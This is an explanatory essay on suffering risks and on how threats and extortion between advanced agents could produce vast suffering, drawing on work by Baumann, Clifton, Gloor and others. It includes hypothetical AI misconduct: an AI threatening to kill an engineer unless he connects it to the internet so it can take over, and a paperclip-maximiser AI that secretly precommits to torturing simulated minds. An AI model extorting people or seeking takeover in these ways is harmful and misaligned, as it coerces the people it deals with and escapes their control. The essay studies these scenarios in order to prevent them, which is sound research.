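# Threats and extortion as a route to futures worse than extinction

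## What is a suffering risk, and what counts as a threat?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. The idea comes from a small field of research on the far future. Most researchers in that field have focused on human extinction, but those who study s-risks worry more about futures in which a great many minds exist and have terrible lives. Some of them think such a future is most likely to come about through a threat, in which one powerful agent says it will do something horrible to what another agent cares about unless its demands are met, the other refuses, and the first follows through.

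### Two definitions

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of severe suffering across the cosmos, in an amount "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Max Daniel gave this definition in *S-risks* (2017), an introductory talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), the research group at the centre of the field. In CLR's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an early case for reducing such risks, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor credit the essayist Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term in 2013.

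That yardstick is fixed, so it is low for a civilisation spread across a galaxy. In a comment on the post *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, Gloor, who had worked at CLR, wrote that people could apply the old definition to a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants have occasional headaches, and could take CLR to mean that such a future ought not to happen. CLR never meant that, but it kept hearing that the definition put people off. Daniel's wording does require severe suffering, so headaches alone would hardly qualify. Thousands of planets, each with about as much hardship as Earth has known, would qualify easily, though plenty of people would still call that future a good one. Gloor also gave a practical reason for changing the definition: if the label covers problems that even someone who cares about suffering above everything else wouldn't put first, s-risks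 as a class start to sound unimportant.

CLR still used the old wording in December 2019, with a note that it might change, but now counts suffering as significant if it is significant relative to expected future suffering. Expected suffering is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of a million miserable lives counts as ten thousand. An s-risk must therefore account for a sizeable share of all expected suffering, which excludes occasional headaches. Althaus and Gloor restrict the comparison to "action-relevant" suffering, the part that people can do something about, because far more may be beyond anyone's influence.

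The new definition is odd too, because whether something is an s-risk now depends on how much suffering one expects from other sources. If researchers raised their estimate of the suffering from one catastrophe a thousandfold, a second catastrophe could stop being an s-risk without itself changing. The definition also doesn't say how large a share is "significant". Calling executed threats an s-risk therefore implies that they account for a significant share of total expected suffering, a claim that needs an argument.

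### How a future can be worse than extinction

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Althaus and Gloor object that this definition puts extinction and vast suffering in one category, although under many value systems some outcomes are worse than extinction.

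Daniel separates the two using Bostrom's measures of scope, which is how many individuals an event affects, and severity, which is how bad it is for each of them. A fatal car crash is severe but narrow in scope. Lifelong torture with no chance of escape is arguably more severe, though it too may affect only one person. Daniel gives the example of a hen in a battery cage, whose life many people think is so bad that it would be better not to bring her into existence. Anyone who agrees accepts that a life can be worse than no life, and the same comparison then applies to whole futures. Extinction removes everything of value, while the futures that s-risk researchers fear lose most or all of that value and also contain an enormous amount of misery.

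S-risks and existential risks only partly overlap, although Daniel called s-risks the worst existential risks. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. They count this as an s-risk but not an existential risk, since the happy outnumber the unhappy by ten billion to one and humanity may still have reached most of its potential. Moral theories differ on whether such a future is better than an empty universe. In *About us*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) states that suffering, and extreme suffering above all, "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness".

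### Three sources

Daniel retold an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* to show how severe suffering could come about without a villain. In the episode, Matt's job is to persuade digital copies of human minds to run their owners' smart homes. When one copy, Greta, refuses, Matt speeds up her time so that she lives through months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. He does this to make her comply, not because he particularly wants to hurt her.

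Daniel distinguished three routes to an s-risk: accident, evil intent and conflict. His examples of accident include a first generation of artificial minds that can suffer but have no language in which to tell anyone. They also include the stock example of an AI system that cares only about making paperclips, which might run simulations containing sentient beings because the results help it make more. Indifference is enough to cause this kind of accident, and Althaus and Gloor argue that a powerful system with no concern for suffering would create suffering minds for even the slightest benefit to its goals. Writers in the field most often cite factory farming as the precedent.

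Malice requires someone who wants the suffering to happen. Daniel thought it a tiny part of the problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* gives it more attention, partly because psychologists have found that sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism tend to occur together, which suggests that people who enjoy cruelty may also be unusually good at getting power. The guide also covers retribution, the common feeling that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence requires.

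Every party to a conflict may dislike suffering, yet the conflict can still cause it, as most wars do. Suffering caused by threats falls into this category. Althaus and Gloor note that if only one side in a conflict is compassionate, the other side can use this compassion as leverage for extortion by threatening to bring about terrible states of affairs.

The *Beginner's guide* instead divides s-risks into incidental, agential and natural ones. Natural s-risks arise without any agent's doing, for example if animals on distant planets suffer from hunger and disease much as wild animals do on Earth. Malice and conflict both count as agential, since in both cases somebody causes the suffering on purpose. The older division is more useful for thinking about threats because it separates malice from conflict, and the two call for different remedies. Keeping sadists out of power would not stop a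 threatener who has no taste for cruelty and would be happy to have its demand met without anyone being harmed.

The likelihood of any of this is a matter of judgement. Daniel held in 2017 that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. The guide, written later, concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction.

### Threats, extortion, retaliation and trade

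A threat is a declared intention to harm another agent unless it complies with a demand. In this literature, an agent is anything that has goals and acts on them, such as a person, a state, or perhaps an AI system. The agent making the threat is the threatener, and the agent facing it is the target. Theorists represent an agent's preferences by giving each possible outcome a number, called its utility, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers more.

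*Factors of extortion scenarios*, by Tobias Baumann, gives an example in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If Bob pays, he ends with $9,000 and Alice with $11,000. If he refuses and she presses the button, he has nothing and she has $9,500. If he refuses and she doesn't press it, both keep their $10,000.

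Bob does not know whether Alice will press the button, so he has to compare expected costs. Paying costs him a certain $1,000, while refusing has an expected cost of $10,000 times the probability that she presses it. In a single encounter with nothing else at stake, he does better to pay if he puts that probability above one in ten. But once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gains her nothing, and Bob can see this as well as she can. She therefore needs a commitment, a way of binding herself beforehand to do what she will later have no reason to do. The commitment is credible if Bob has good reason to believe she will keep it. An executed threat is one that the threatener carries out after the target refuses. In Baumann's example, it leaves both Alice and Bob with less money than any other outcome.

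Alice's demand is hard to distinguish from an ordinary sale, because Bob hands over money, Alice doesn't press the button, and both end up better off than if she had pressed it. Baumann notes that, in terms of payoffs, extortion is equivalent to bargaining over the gains from trade. He distinguishes the two by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if each agent had acted as it would by default, which he suggests could be defined as "what you would have done if you were just maximizing your own utility". In trade, both agents change what they do in a way that leaves both better off than under the default. In extortion, one agent threatens to make the other worse off than under the default unless it gets resources, and carrying out the threat usually harms the threatener too, or at least does not help. Retaliation also leaves both sides worse off, but the agent retaliates only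 if the other has done something harmful or uncooperative.

Alice's threat clearly meets the test for extortion, because she would never spend $500 to ruin Bob without the prospect of getting his $1,000. Terrorists who seize a journalist and demand a ransom are also committing extortion. If the journalist's government then attacks the group, that is retaliation. If the government had announced beforehand that it would attack any group that took its citizens, it made a threat but did not extort anyone.

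A less clear case is that some laws punish people who fail to help a stranger in danger. A pure egoist would by default walk past, so the state is threatening to make him worse off than his default unless he gives up time and effort, which is technically extortion by Baumann's definition. Yet people on the whole gain from such a law, because anyone may one day be the stranger. Baumann allows that one could equally describe it as trade, perhaps with each citizen accepting the duty in return for everyone else accepting it. He suggests that it may matter more whether the average agent is better off with the practice than without it. That would explain why most people condemn extortion but tolerate proportionate retaliation, which helps to keep others cooperative. But this standard applies to general practices, so it is of little help to two parties in the middle of a dispute.

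The default is also hard to observe. Suppose a factory pollutes a river and its managers ask a farmer downstream for money to stop. If the pollution is a by-product of profitable manufacture, the factory's default is to pollute, and the payment is trade. If the managers pollute only to get the farmer's money, it is extortion. The farmer sees the same dirty water and receives the same demand in both cases. To apply the test, he has to know what the managers would have done if he had had no money, and they have an incentive to mislead him about that. Baumann himself calls the notion of a default vague. This vagueness matters for any agent that wants to refuse all extortion and still trade freely, because it has to classify each offer before answering.

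Legitimate threats can also be dangerous. Baumann focuses on extortion for simplicity, but he considers retaliatory threats comparably worrying. If a justified threat of retaliation fails to deter, whoever made it must either back down or carry out the harm.

### The researchers

Much of the argument about threats comes from a few people with ties to CLR. CLR began as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, part of a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. In 2017 it was called the Foundational Research Institute, and at the end of 2021 it became an independent British charity. Its two current lines of research are experiments on harmful "personas" in AI language models and work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave no party worse off, however the bargaining would have gone.

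Anthony DiGiovanni leads that second line of work. Jesse Clifton, who has written with him about conflict between AI systems, ran CLR until January 2025, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). Clifton now sits on its board, as does Baumann, who also co-founded the separate Center for Reducing Suffering and wrote a book on s-risks, *Avoiding the Worst*. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page lists Caspar Oesterheld as an adviser. He was a researcher there from 2016 to 2018, then took a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, and now works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He studies decision theory (what makes a choice rational) and cooperation between AI systems. All four have worked for CLR, advised it or helped to govern it, so their agreement on a point should not be counted as four independent judgements.

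## How could a threat between advanced agents cause astronomical suffering?

These researchers worry most about threats from an agent that is indifferent to suffering and wants the resources of one that cares about it. If the threatener carries out such a threat in a civilisation that has settled many stars, it could cause far more suffering than has occurred in all of Earth's history.

### A worked example

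Suppose two AI systems have divided a thousand stars between them and neither can easily conquer the other. One controls 600 stars, and its makers built it to minimize suffering. The other controls 400 and wants only to make as many paperclips as possible.

The paperclip maximiser demands 100 stars. If it doesn't get them, it will surround ten of its own stars with computers and use them to run minds in constant agony. If the computers around one star can run 10^15 minds, those around ten stars can run 10^16, which is more than a million for every person now alive.

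If the compassionate system gives in, it will lose a sixth of its territory and might encourage more demands. If it refuses and the threat is a bluff, it loses nothing. It has good reason to think the threat is a bluff, because carrying it out after a refusal would mean giving up ten stars' worth of paperclips for no return. The compassionate system refuses, and the maximiser builds the computers, because before making the demand it had rewritten its own program to do so automatically if refused. The compassionate system didn't know this, and the maximiser had no way to prove it.

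Afterwards the compassionate system still has 600 stars, the maximiser has 390 left for paperclips, and 10^16 minds are in agony. Both systems would have been better off if the maximiser had never made the demand. Neither wanted suffering for its own sake, and the ten stars are only one per cent of the territory.

### What the example assumes

Such a threat needs at least two powerful agents, because a single ruler of everything would have nobody to threaten it. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for CLR, wrote that one dominant actor would seem to make conflict less likely, at least once it had achieved dominance. But he doubted that it is that simple, citing work in international relations on which balances of power are safest. Even a single ruler of Earth might have rivals elsewhere in space. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused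 AI safety*, suggested that life in the universe may be common enough for AI systems that colonise space to encounter one another eventually. Clifton thought that catastrophic failures of cooperation could also occur among people who use narrow but powerful AI tools, so the threatener could be a government rather than an AI system.

The threatener must also be able to create suffering on this scale. Digital minds would be the easiest way to do this if they can suffer, but nobody knows whether they can. Gloor argued that evolution has produced plenty of sentient minds, which weakly suggests that some of the easiest ways to build a mind produce minds that can suffer. If computer programs can't suffer, the threatener would need living creatures and somewhere to keep them, and could create far fewer victims with each star's energy. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*,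 pointed out that life on planets captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and that a civilisation using more of it could run vastly more computation. The target's beliefs also matter, because a target that wrongly thought programs could suffer might give in to a threat that would have hurt nobody, while one that wrongly thought they couldn't would ignore a real one.

Then the target has to refuse. In the example it misjudges the threatener, but a target might also refuse on principle or be unable to meet the demand. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann considers several extortionists who threaten the same target, each trying to outbid the others with a worse threat. The target couldn't satisfy all of them, so some would be more likely to carry out their threats. He tentatively doubts that such "threat auctions" would work well, because a target facing many demands has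 more reason to adopt a general policy of refusing, which would deter the threateners.

The most doubtful requirement is that the threatener carries out the threat after the target refuses. Clifton treats this as an inefficiency much like war, since causing the harm uses the threatener's resources and may provoke retaliation. The threatener therefore needs a way to commit itself, which can be difficult. In Baumann's example, an AI system wants an engineer to connect it to the internet so that it can take over the world, and it threatens to kill him if it takes over without his help. Once it had won, it would no longer have a reason to harm him, so Baumann thinks it unclear whether the system could credibly commit to the threat.

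He adds that showing commitment may be quite difficult when the threatener can only carry out the threat long after the conflict is over. For example, an AI system that had not yet left Earth would struggle to convince anyone that it would cause suffering in distant star systems centuries later because a demand it made today was refused. Threats of astronomical suffering are therefore more plausible between agents that already control the resources to carry them out.

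All of these conditions have to hold, and each makes the scenario less likely. In a 2016 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor argue that powerful agents without compassion might cause vast suffering in several ways, and that the chance of at least one happening may be fairly high even if each is improbable. This supports concern about s-risks in general, but it doesn't show that extortion is likely. Extortion is only one of the ways they list, and the argument gives no reason to think it is the largest risk.

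### Suffering as leverage and as a by-product

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed CLR's agenda in his Alignment Newsletter, considered threats important because he thought conflict and executed threats were the most plausible route to an s-risk. He argued that it would be quite surprising for an amoral AI system to find it useful or good for humans to suffer rather than not exist. He also saw little reason to expect an immoral system, meaning one that wants suffering.

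If a paperclip maximiser had the universe to itself, it would have no reason to make anyone suffer on purpose, because suffering doesn't produce paperclips. It makes others suffer because another agent might give up a hundred stars to prevent it. If that agent cared only about coral reefs, the maximiser would threaten coral reefs instead.

A reader objected that Shah had overlooked suffering that nobody intends. An intergalactic civilisation would have so much computing power that using 0.01 per cent of its resources for programs that contain suffering, such as simulations of nature or extremely realistic video games, would easily cause more suffering than there has been in all of Earth's history. That was CLR's older threshold for an s-risk. In the thousand-star example, 0.01 per cent is a tenth of one star, enough to run 10^14 minds, or more than ten thousand for every person now alive.

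Shah accepted the correction and said he should have written about "the biggest kinds of s-risks", which involve widespread optimisation for suffering, meaning that some agent deliberately arranges resources to produce it. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but it no longer shows that threats matter most. The executed threat in the example creates a hundred times as many suffering minds as the 0.01 per cent, and they probably suffer more intensely, because the threatener chose whatever its target would mind most. Careless simulations, however, can happen without a second agent, a demand or a refusal. Which of the two contributes more to expected suffering depends on how probable each is.

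The reader also thought that unintended suffering could be unusually easy to prevent. Most people would have at most a weak preference for or against keeping such programs, so a small group that strongly opposed suffering might well get its way. This is a reason for someone who wants to reduce s-risks to work on unintended suffering, even if threats would cause more suffering.

Earlier writers had described such by-products. Tomasik expected a paperclip maximiser to experiment on sentient creatures and build many possibly sentient robots. In all of Gloor's scenarios for an uncontrolled AI system, the suffering was a by-product of what the system built in pursuit of other goals. He reasoned that the amount of suffering would therefore depend on what the system had to give up to build these things. A paperclip maximiser loses paperclips whenever it spends resources on simulations, so it may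 run few of them. A "paperclip protector", whose only goal is to keep a single paperclip safe, has almost all its resources to spare. Gloor concluded that people who want to reduce suffering should steer away from systems with such easily satisfied goals.

The effect of easily satisfied goals on threats is less clear. A paperclip protector could carry out a threat while giving up almost nothing, which would make the threat more believable. But it would have little reason to demand anyone else's stars unless it thought it needed them to keep the paperclip safe. A maximiser always wants more stars, but it gives something up whenever it carries out a threat.

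### Why compassionate agents attract threats

An agent that cares only about its own territory can protect most of what it values by defending its borders. An agent that cares about suffering everywhere can't do this, because a threatener such as the paperclip maximiser can create suffering deep inside its own territory. The paperclip maximiser would lose nothing if the compassionate system created suffering in return, so the compassionate system would have to threaten something else, such as an attack on paperclip factories.

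A target's concern for suffering may also have no upper limit. If the target considers the suffering of ten thousand minds ten times as bad as that of one thousand, a threatener can increase the pressure by threatening to make more minds suffer. A threatener can rarely do this with possessions, because it can destroy something like a house only once.

*ASI Already Knows About Torture*, a defence of talking openly about s-risks, objects to this part of the scenario. It argues that threatening simulated beings is a poor way to coerce people. If the president of the United States were told that 10^50 simulated beings would be tortured for a billion subjective years unless he complied, he would be puzzled and go back to work. A threat against one identifiable American whose fate could affect the next election would be much more effective. Philosophers who do care about simulated beings also care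 about their families, careers and funding, and a threatener willing to torture simulations would be willing to target those too.

This is a good objection to the scenario as a story about present-day politics, but it is weaker if the target is an AI system built to reduce suffering wherever it occurs. Such a system has no family or career to threaten, so threats to harm others may be the only ones that influence it. The scenario therefore assumes that an agent with impartial compassion will one day hold a large share of all resources. If no powerful agent ever cares about digital minds, nobody will have a reason to threaten them, but they will also have no powerful protector against careless use.

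Baumann expects extortionists to choose the target they judge most vulnerable. A target that shares the threatened value with other powerful agents may be able to join them in retaliating. The threatener may even partly share the value, in which case carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener too. Baumann stresses that this protection comes from sharing values with powerful agents, so winning over many people with no power would add little.

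Baumann thinks the risk of extortion gives people who care about suffering only a weak reason to persuade others to care about it too, because the more widely a value spreads, the more likely extortionists are to target it instead of some other value. He doesn't say whether this effect outweighs the benefit of having more people share the value. That probably depends on whether the new adherents act together. He compares one target that owns $10,000 with ten people who own $1,000 each. If the ten don't coordinate, an extortionist can threaten them one at a time without fear of retaliation. If they coordinate perfectly, the extortionist stands to gain less from each of them than from the single target and still faces retaliation from all ten.

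CLR faced this difficulty. When it introduced its agenda in 2019, it mentioned that it also supported work to promote concern for digital minds. That concern would make careless mistreatment of digital minds less likely, but it would also give extortionists more targets who cared about such mistreatment. Baumann mentions that persuading people to disapprove of extortion as a practice, whatever value it targets, avoids part of the problem. Such disapproval would protect even values that few people share, without making any particular value more attractive to threaten.

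### How the idea developed

Tomasik's essay, first written in December 2011 and updated until 2019, lists four scenarios for future suffering, none of which involves a threat. Humans might spread wild animals to other planets, or run simulations that contain sentient beings. Advanced AI systems might rely on subroutines that feel something like pain. The fourth scenario, "black swans", covers whatever nobody has thought of yet. Tomasik thought it about 70 per cent likely that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevented, a figure he could reach without assuming any extortion. The essay mentions war as something an AI system might simulate in such detail that the simulated soldiers would suffer.

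The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2013 essay *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* gave conflict more prominence. It called the extent of future cooperation one of the most important factors in how the future turns out, and war a key risk. It warned that hostile countries could race to build artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-like abilities, and take less care over it. Such a race might make the future 10 to 1,000 per cent worse than a slow and cautious approach would. The extra suffering in this account still comes from haste and neglect.

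Gloor's June 2016 report came closer to the threat scenario. He described uncontrolled AI systems meeting other superintelligences in space, including some that are building civilisations of happy beings, and thought they might compromise or fight over resources. This puts an indifferent agent and a compassionate one in the same dispute, but he doesn't mention extortion. Althaus and Gloor mention it in their essay, published that September, but they last edited the essay in August 2019, so the sentence about extortion may have been added after 2016.

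Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, published in *Informatica*, argued that risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks) are comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability. Around the same time, Baumann was working on ways to protect AI systems from extortion. Clifton credits him with proposing surrogate goals in work from 2017 and 2018. These are harmless extra goals meant to draw threats away from what matters.

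When CLR introduced its research agenda online in December 2019, it wrote that strategic threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI agents or by humans with AI assistance, "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering". It used the Cold War as a historical example and argued that advanced AI could considerably increase the potential harm from such threats, but it did not estimate how likely they were. The Cold War supports only part of the claim, since it shows that powerful states make terrible threats, but the nuclear powers never carried out the threats they made against each other.

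In the full agenda, published in January 2020, Clifton wrote that AI systems might become able to commit themselves in ways that humans can't, to rewrite themselves or build successors, and to model one another much more accurately. These abilities could help two sides reach an agreement and keep it, but they could also help a threatener bind itself to a threat. Clifton thought losses from failed bargaining might increase massively with the capabilities of those involved. In the worked example, a single failed bargain produces 10^16 victims because the threatener can spare ten stars.

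The Center for Reducing Suffering also says that agents in an escalating war might threaten to bring about worst-case outcomes to force the other side to yield. The Center on Long-Term Risk's later beginner's guide reports a broader hypothesis, that the most likely foreseeable cause of s-risks is advanced technology in the hands of agents willing to cause massive suffering in pursuit of their goals, whether or not they intend the suffering. This includes agents that carry out threats and agents that run cruel simulations because they don't care about the suffering. The guide adds that further research may identify other likely sources, since work on s-risks began only recently.

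## When does making a threat pay?

Even an agent that doesn't mind hurting others has to consider whether a threat is worth making. It gains if the target yields, but loses if the target refuses and the agent carries out the threat. Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives a way to weigh this gain and loss, using the example of Alice and her button.

### Three ratios

Baumann compares three outcomes. In outcome a the target yields, in outcome b nothing happens, and in outcome c the threatener carries out the threat. Outcome b includes the case in which the target refuses and the threatener backs down. A 1 after the letter marks the threatener's utility and a 2 marks the target's, so a1 is what the threatener gets if the target yields. He then defines three ratios:

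- r1 = (a1 − b1)/(b1 − c1), the threatener's gain if the target yields, divided by its loss if it carries out the threat.
- r2 = (b2 − a2)/(a2 − c2), the target's loss from yielding, divided by how much more it would lose if the threatener carried out the threat.
- t = (b2 − c2)/(b1 − c1), the harm to the target divided by the cost to the threatener.

Alice demands $1,000 from Bob. Pressing the button would cost her $500 and cost Bob all of his $10,000. So r1 = 1,000/500 = 2, r2 = 1,000/9,000, or about 0.11, and t = 10,000/500 = 20.

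Baumann expects extortion to work well only if r1 is above 1, r2 is below 1 and t is above 1. He calls these thresholds heuristic and doesn't derive them, but expected values give a rough basis for the first two. If Alice is certain to press the button after a refusal, she gains on average when the probability that Bob yields is above 1/(1 + r1), which is one in three in this example. Bob does better to yield when the probability that Alice would press the button after a refusal is above r2/(1 + r2), which is one in ten. Both probabilities are one half when r1 and r2 equal 1, so the thresholds pick out threats for which Alice would gain, and Bob would do better to yield, at even odds. There is nothing special about even odds, and a threat with r1 = 0.5 still benefits Alice on average if she is 70 per cent sure that Bob will yield.

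Cold War strategists used break-even probabilities of this kind. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), the economist Daniel Ellsberg defined the Soviet "critical risk" as the probability of an American nuclear attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between waiting and striking first.

The table shows how changes to the example affect the ratios and the two probabilities.

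| Version of the example | r1 | r2 | t | Alice gains if Bob yields with a probability above | Bob should pay if he thinks the probability of execution is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.11 | 20 | 33% | 10% |
| Button costs Alice $5,000 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 2 | 83% | 10% |
| Alice demands $10 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 98% | 0.1% |
| Alice demands $9,000 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 5% | 90% |
| Bob has a counterthreat | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 71% | 9% |

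In Baumann's example, Bob might pay $10 to avoid any risk of ruin, but the demand is hardly worth making because Alice would be risking $500 to gain $10. A $9,000 demand would be very profitable if Bob paid, but he has little reason to, since paying is almost as bad as losing everything. By Baumann's thresholds, Alice can sensibly ask for anything between $500 and $5,000.

He thinks that one unfavourable ratio is enough to make extortion infeasible. This makes sense for r1 and r2, because Alice won't make a threat that gains her too little and Bob won't pay a demand that costs him too much. His example is the Cold War, when either superpower could have devastated the other at a cost far below the damage done, and each would have paid a lot to avoid that. But it made no sense to demand money under threat of nuclear attack, because the other side would have struck back, which made r1 tiny.

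The case for t is weaker. Baumann imagines a button that destroys all of Alice's money as well as Bob's, so that t = 1, and says her threat would not be credible. But r1 is then only 0.1, which already rules the threat out. Whenever the demand is a sum of money that both value equally, the other two conditions guarantee that t is above 2, because Alice's cost must be smaller than the demand and the demand must be smaller than half of Bob's possible loss.

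The value of t also depends on the units used for utility. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by ten would change none of his choices and would leave r1 and r2 unchanged, but it would make t ten times as large. Dollars give Alice and Bob a common scale, but a paperclip maximiser and a system built to minimise suffering don't have one, so it is unclear what "t above 1" would mean for them.

Favourable ratios are not enough either. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) models a threatener who can't bind herself in advance and can carry out her threat only once. In this model, she gets nothing from her victim if carrying it out costs her anything. By this result, Alice would get nothing even if pressing the button cost her one cent. The ratios therefore matter only for a threatener who can make the threat believable. Why a capable agent would actually carry it out is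 a separate question.

### Counterthreats

Suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann shows that this is equivalent to a version in which Bob has no button and Alice's destroys $2,500 of her money and $11,000 of his, leaving him in debt. The equivalence is derived without any judgement about what people would do. Bob's button cuts r1 from 2 to 0.4 and t from 20 to 4.4, so Alice now needs to be more than 71 per cent sure that Bob will yield.

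The counterthreat also makes refusing slightly riskier for Bob, since he would lose another $1,000 by pressing his own button. His r2 falls from 0.11 to 0.1, so he has a little more reason to pay. A counterthreat helps Bob only by making the threat unattractive to Alice before she commits herself.

Bob must also convince Alice that he would press the button. Baumann thinks this may be easier than making a threat credible, because people find it more natural to commit to retaliation than to extortion. Bob could also vow to punish Alice for making a threat, whether or not she carries it out.

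But preparing to retaliate can look just like preparing to attack. Ellsberg gives the example of placing American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. They would barely make a surprise attack less attractive to the Soviet Union, which could destroy them first. Yet they would make an American first strike much worse for the Soviet Union, so even a moderate suspicion that one was coming might make Soviet leaders attack. Baumann warns in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that threateners may punish agents who adopt measures hostile to them, to discourage such measures. They would aim this punishment at whatever the target cares about most.

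### How much to threaten and how much to demand

Alice can choose the size of both her demand and her threat. A larger demand raises both r1 and r2, so she has more to gain but Bob has more reason to refuse. A larger threat lowers both, because it frightens Bob more and would be worse for Alice to carry out.

Suppose it costs Alice five cents to destroy each dollar of Bob's. If she demands $1,000 and threatens to destroy $2,000, r1 is 10 and r2 is 1. If she threatens to destroy all $10,000, r1 is 2 and r2 is 0.11. In both cases t is 20. Baumann concludes that threateners wouldn't necessarily make their threats as large as possible, but he asks for a better formal account of how they would choose. *Research priorities for preventing threats* includes this question too, along with the more basic one of which game-theoretical models suit threats. Making a threat may itself use resources, such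 as preparation time. Baumann suggests that if it uses a lot, some threateners would be deterred and others would make bigger threats and demands.

A model of kidnapping gives a derived answer for the size of the demand. Reinhard Selten published it in 1976, and Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping Model*, restate and extend it. A kidnapper demands a ransom and the family may offer less. He has nothing to gain by killing the hostage, but he may do so irrationally if he thinks the offer too low. If the family offers nothing, he does so with probability k, and this probability falls in proportion to the share of the demand that they offer. The family's loss if the hostage dies is W, and the police catch the kidnapper with probability q, in which case the family recovers any ransom. The family does best to pay in full any demand up to

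k/(1 + k) × W/(1 − q).

As his demand rises above this point, they offer less, and they offer nothing once it reaches k/(1 − k) × W/(1 − q). The kidnapper does best by asking for the largest sum they will pay in full.

In Bob's case W is $10,000. If there are no police and k is 0.1, Alice's best demand is about $909. If she asks for $1,000, Bob offers only $500, and at about $1,111 he offers nothing. If k is 0.5 instead, her best demand is $3,333. The more likely she is to carry out the threat, the more she can ask for. Selten assumes this probability instead of explaining it, so his model shows what a believable threat is worth but not how Alice could make hers believable.

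In the model, kidnappers demand a larger ransom if the police become better at catching them, because the family is more likely to get its money back. The kidnapper's expected profit still falls. Iqbal and colleagues let the chance of capture depend on whether the kidnapper has killed the hostage. In their formula, the demand falls if the police become better specifically at catching kidnappers who kill, provided the family's loss is greater when the killer goes free.

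A threatener may do better still if it can divide the threat into small pieces. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, cite Henry Kissinger's 1957 remark that the United States had never turned its nuclear monopoly into a political advantage. Baumann's ratios don't explain this well, because no other country could have retaliated in kind. Schwarz and Sonin's explanation is that a nuclear attack was all or nothing. In their model, an aggressor gains far more bargaining power if she can take a visible step that has only a small chance of starting a war. If no war follows, she has shown that she is willing to take the risk, and she can take it again. She may be able to extract everything the weaker side would give up to avoid war, even if war would hurt her too.

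American restraint may have other explanations, including moral ones, so the nuclear example isn't conclusive. But the model fits threats of suffering fairly well. A threatener that can run digital minds could make a thousand of them suffer today and ten thousand tomorrow, so it wouldn't have to rely on one enormous threat.

A threatener also has to decide what to threaten, often without knowing how much the target cares about it. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, shows that it won't always choose the threat to which the target is most vulnerable on average. In one of his examples, a vulnerability of x is worth 1 − 1/x to the threatener. A known vulnerability of 2 is then worth 0.5, while one that is equally likely to be 1 or 4 averages 2.5 but is worth only 0.375 on average. Such a threatener can prefer a vulnerability it knows well to one that is higher on average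 but less certain. Baumann says it isn't clear whether real threateners' preferences have this shape.

### Reputation, rivals and coalitions

Everything so far concerns one threatener and one target. If Alice had twenty targets like Bob and one of them refused, she could press the button, lose $500 and collect $19,000 from the other nineteen. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* makes this point about blackmailers, protection rackets and empires demanding tribute, and argues that an extortionist may even want one target to resist, because punishing that target frightens the rest. The cost in r1 then helps the extortionist collect from the other targets.

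The essay argues that when many threateners face one target, the target has a strong reason to resist, because yielding to one would encourage the others. The threateners, by contrast, have no other targets to impress. With many threateners and many targets, each side wants to look resolute, and several stable patterns of behaviour are possible. With only two powers, as in the Cold War, the outcome depends heavily on the individuals in charge.

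Baumann expects a reputation for carrying out threats to hurt the threatener in most cases, because it drives away potential trading partners, though he says this is far from clear. Such a reputation can still help, and it helps most against targets who can't get away. A shopkeeper can refuse to trade with someone known for wrecking deals, but can't so easily avoid a gang that burns down shops.

The number of targets can matter even without reputation. *Credible threats in extortion* models a gang that invests in advance, while its potential victims are unsure what investment it made. With few victims, the only equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour) has no extortion. With many victims, this equilibrium disappears, and the remaining ones involve extortion and some expected violence.

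Bob also has to consider how other people would respond if he paid Alice. If four of them made the same demand as a result, and he paid them too, yielding would cost him $5,000 and his r2 would rise from 0.11 to 1. This is one reason to adopt a policy of refusing, though it is harder to say whether such a policy reduces the number of executed threats.

Rival threateners can also make each other's threats unprofitable. If ten people with buttons like Alice's each demanded $1,000 at once, paying them all would cost Bob everything he was trying to protect, and paying only some would leave him exposed to the others. He would have no reason to pay, which supports Baumann's doubt that threat auctions would work well. But if each threatener had committed to carrying out their threat before learning of the others, Bob would probably lose his money even though refusing was his best response.

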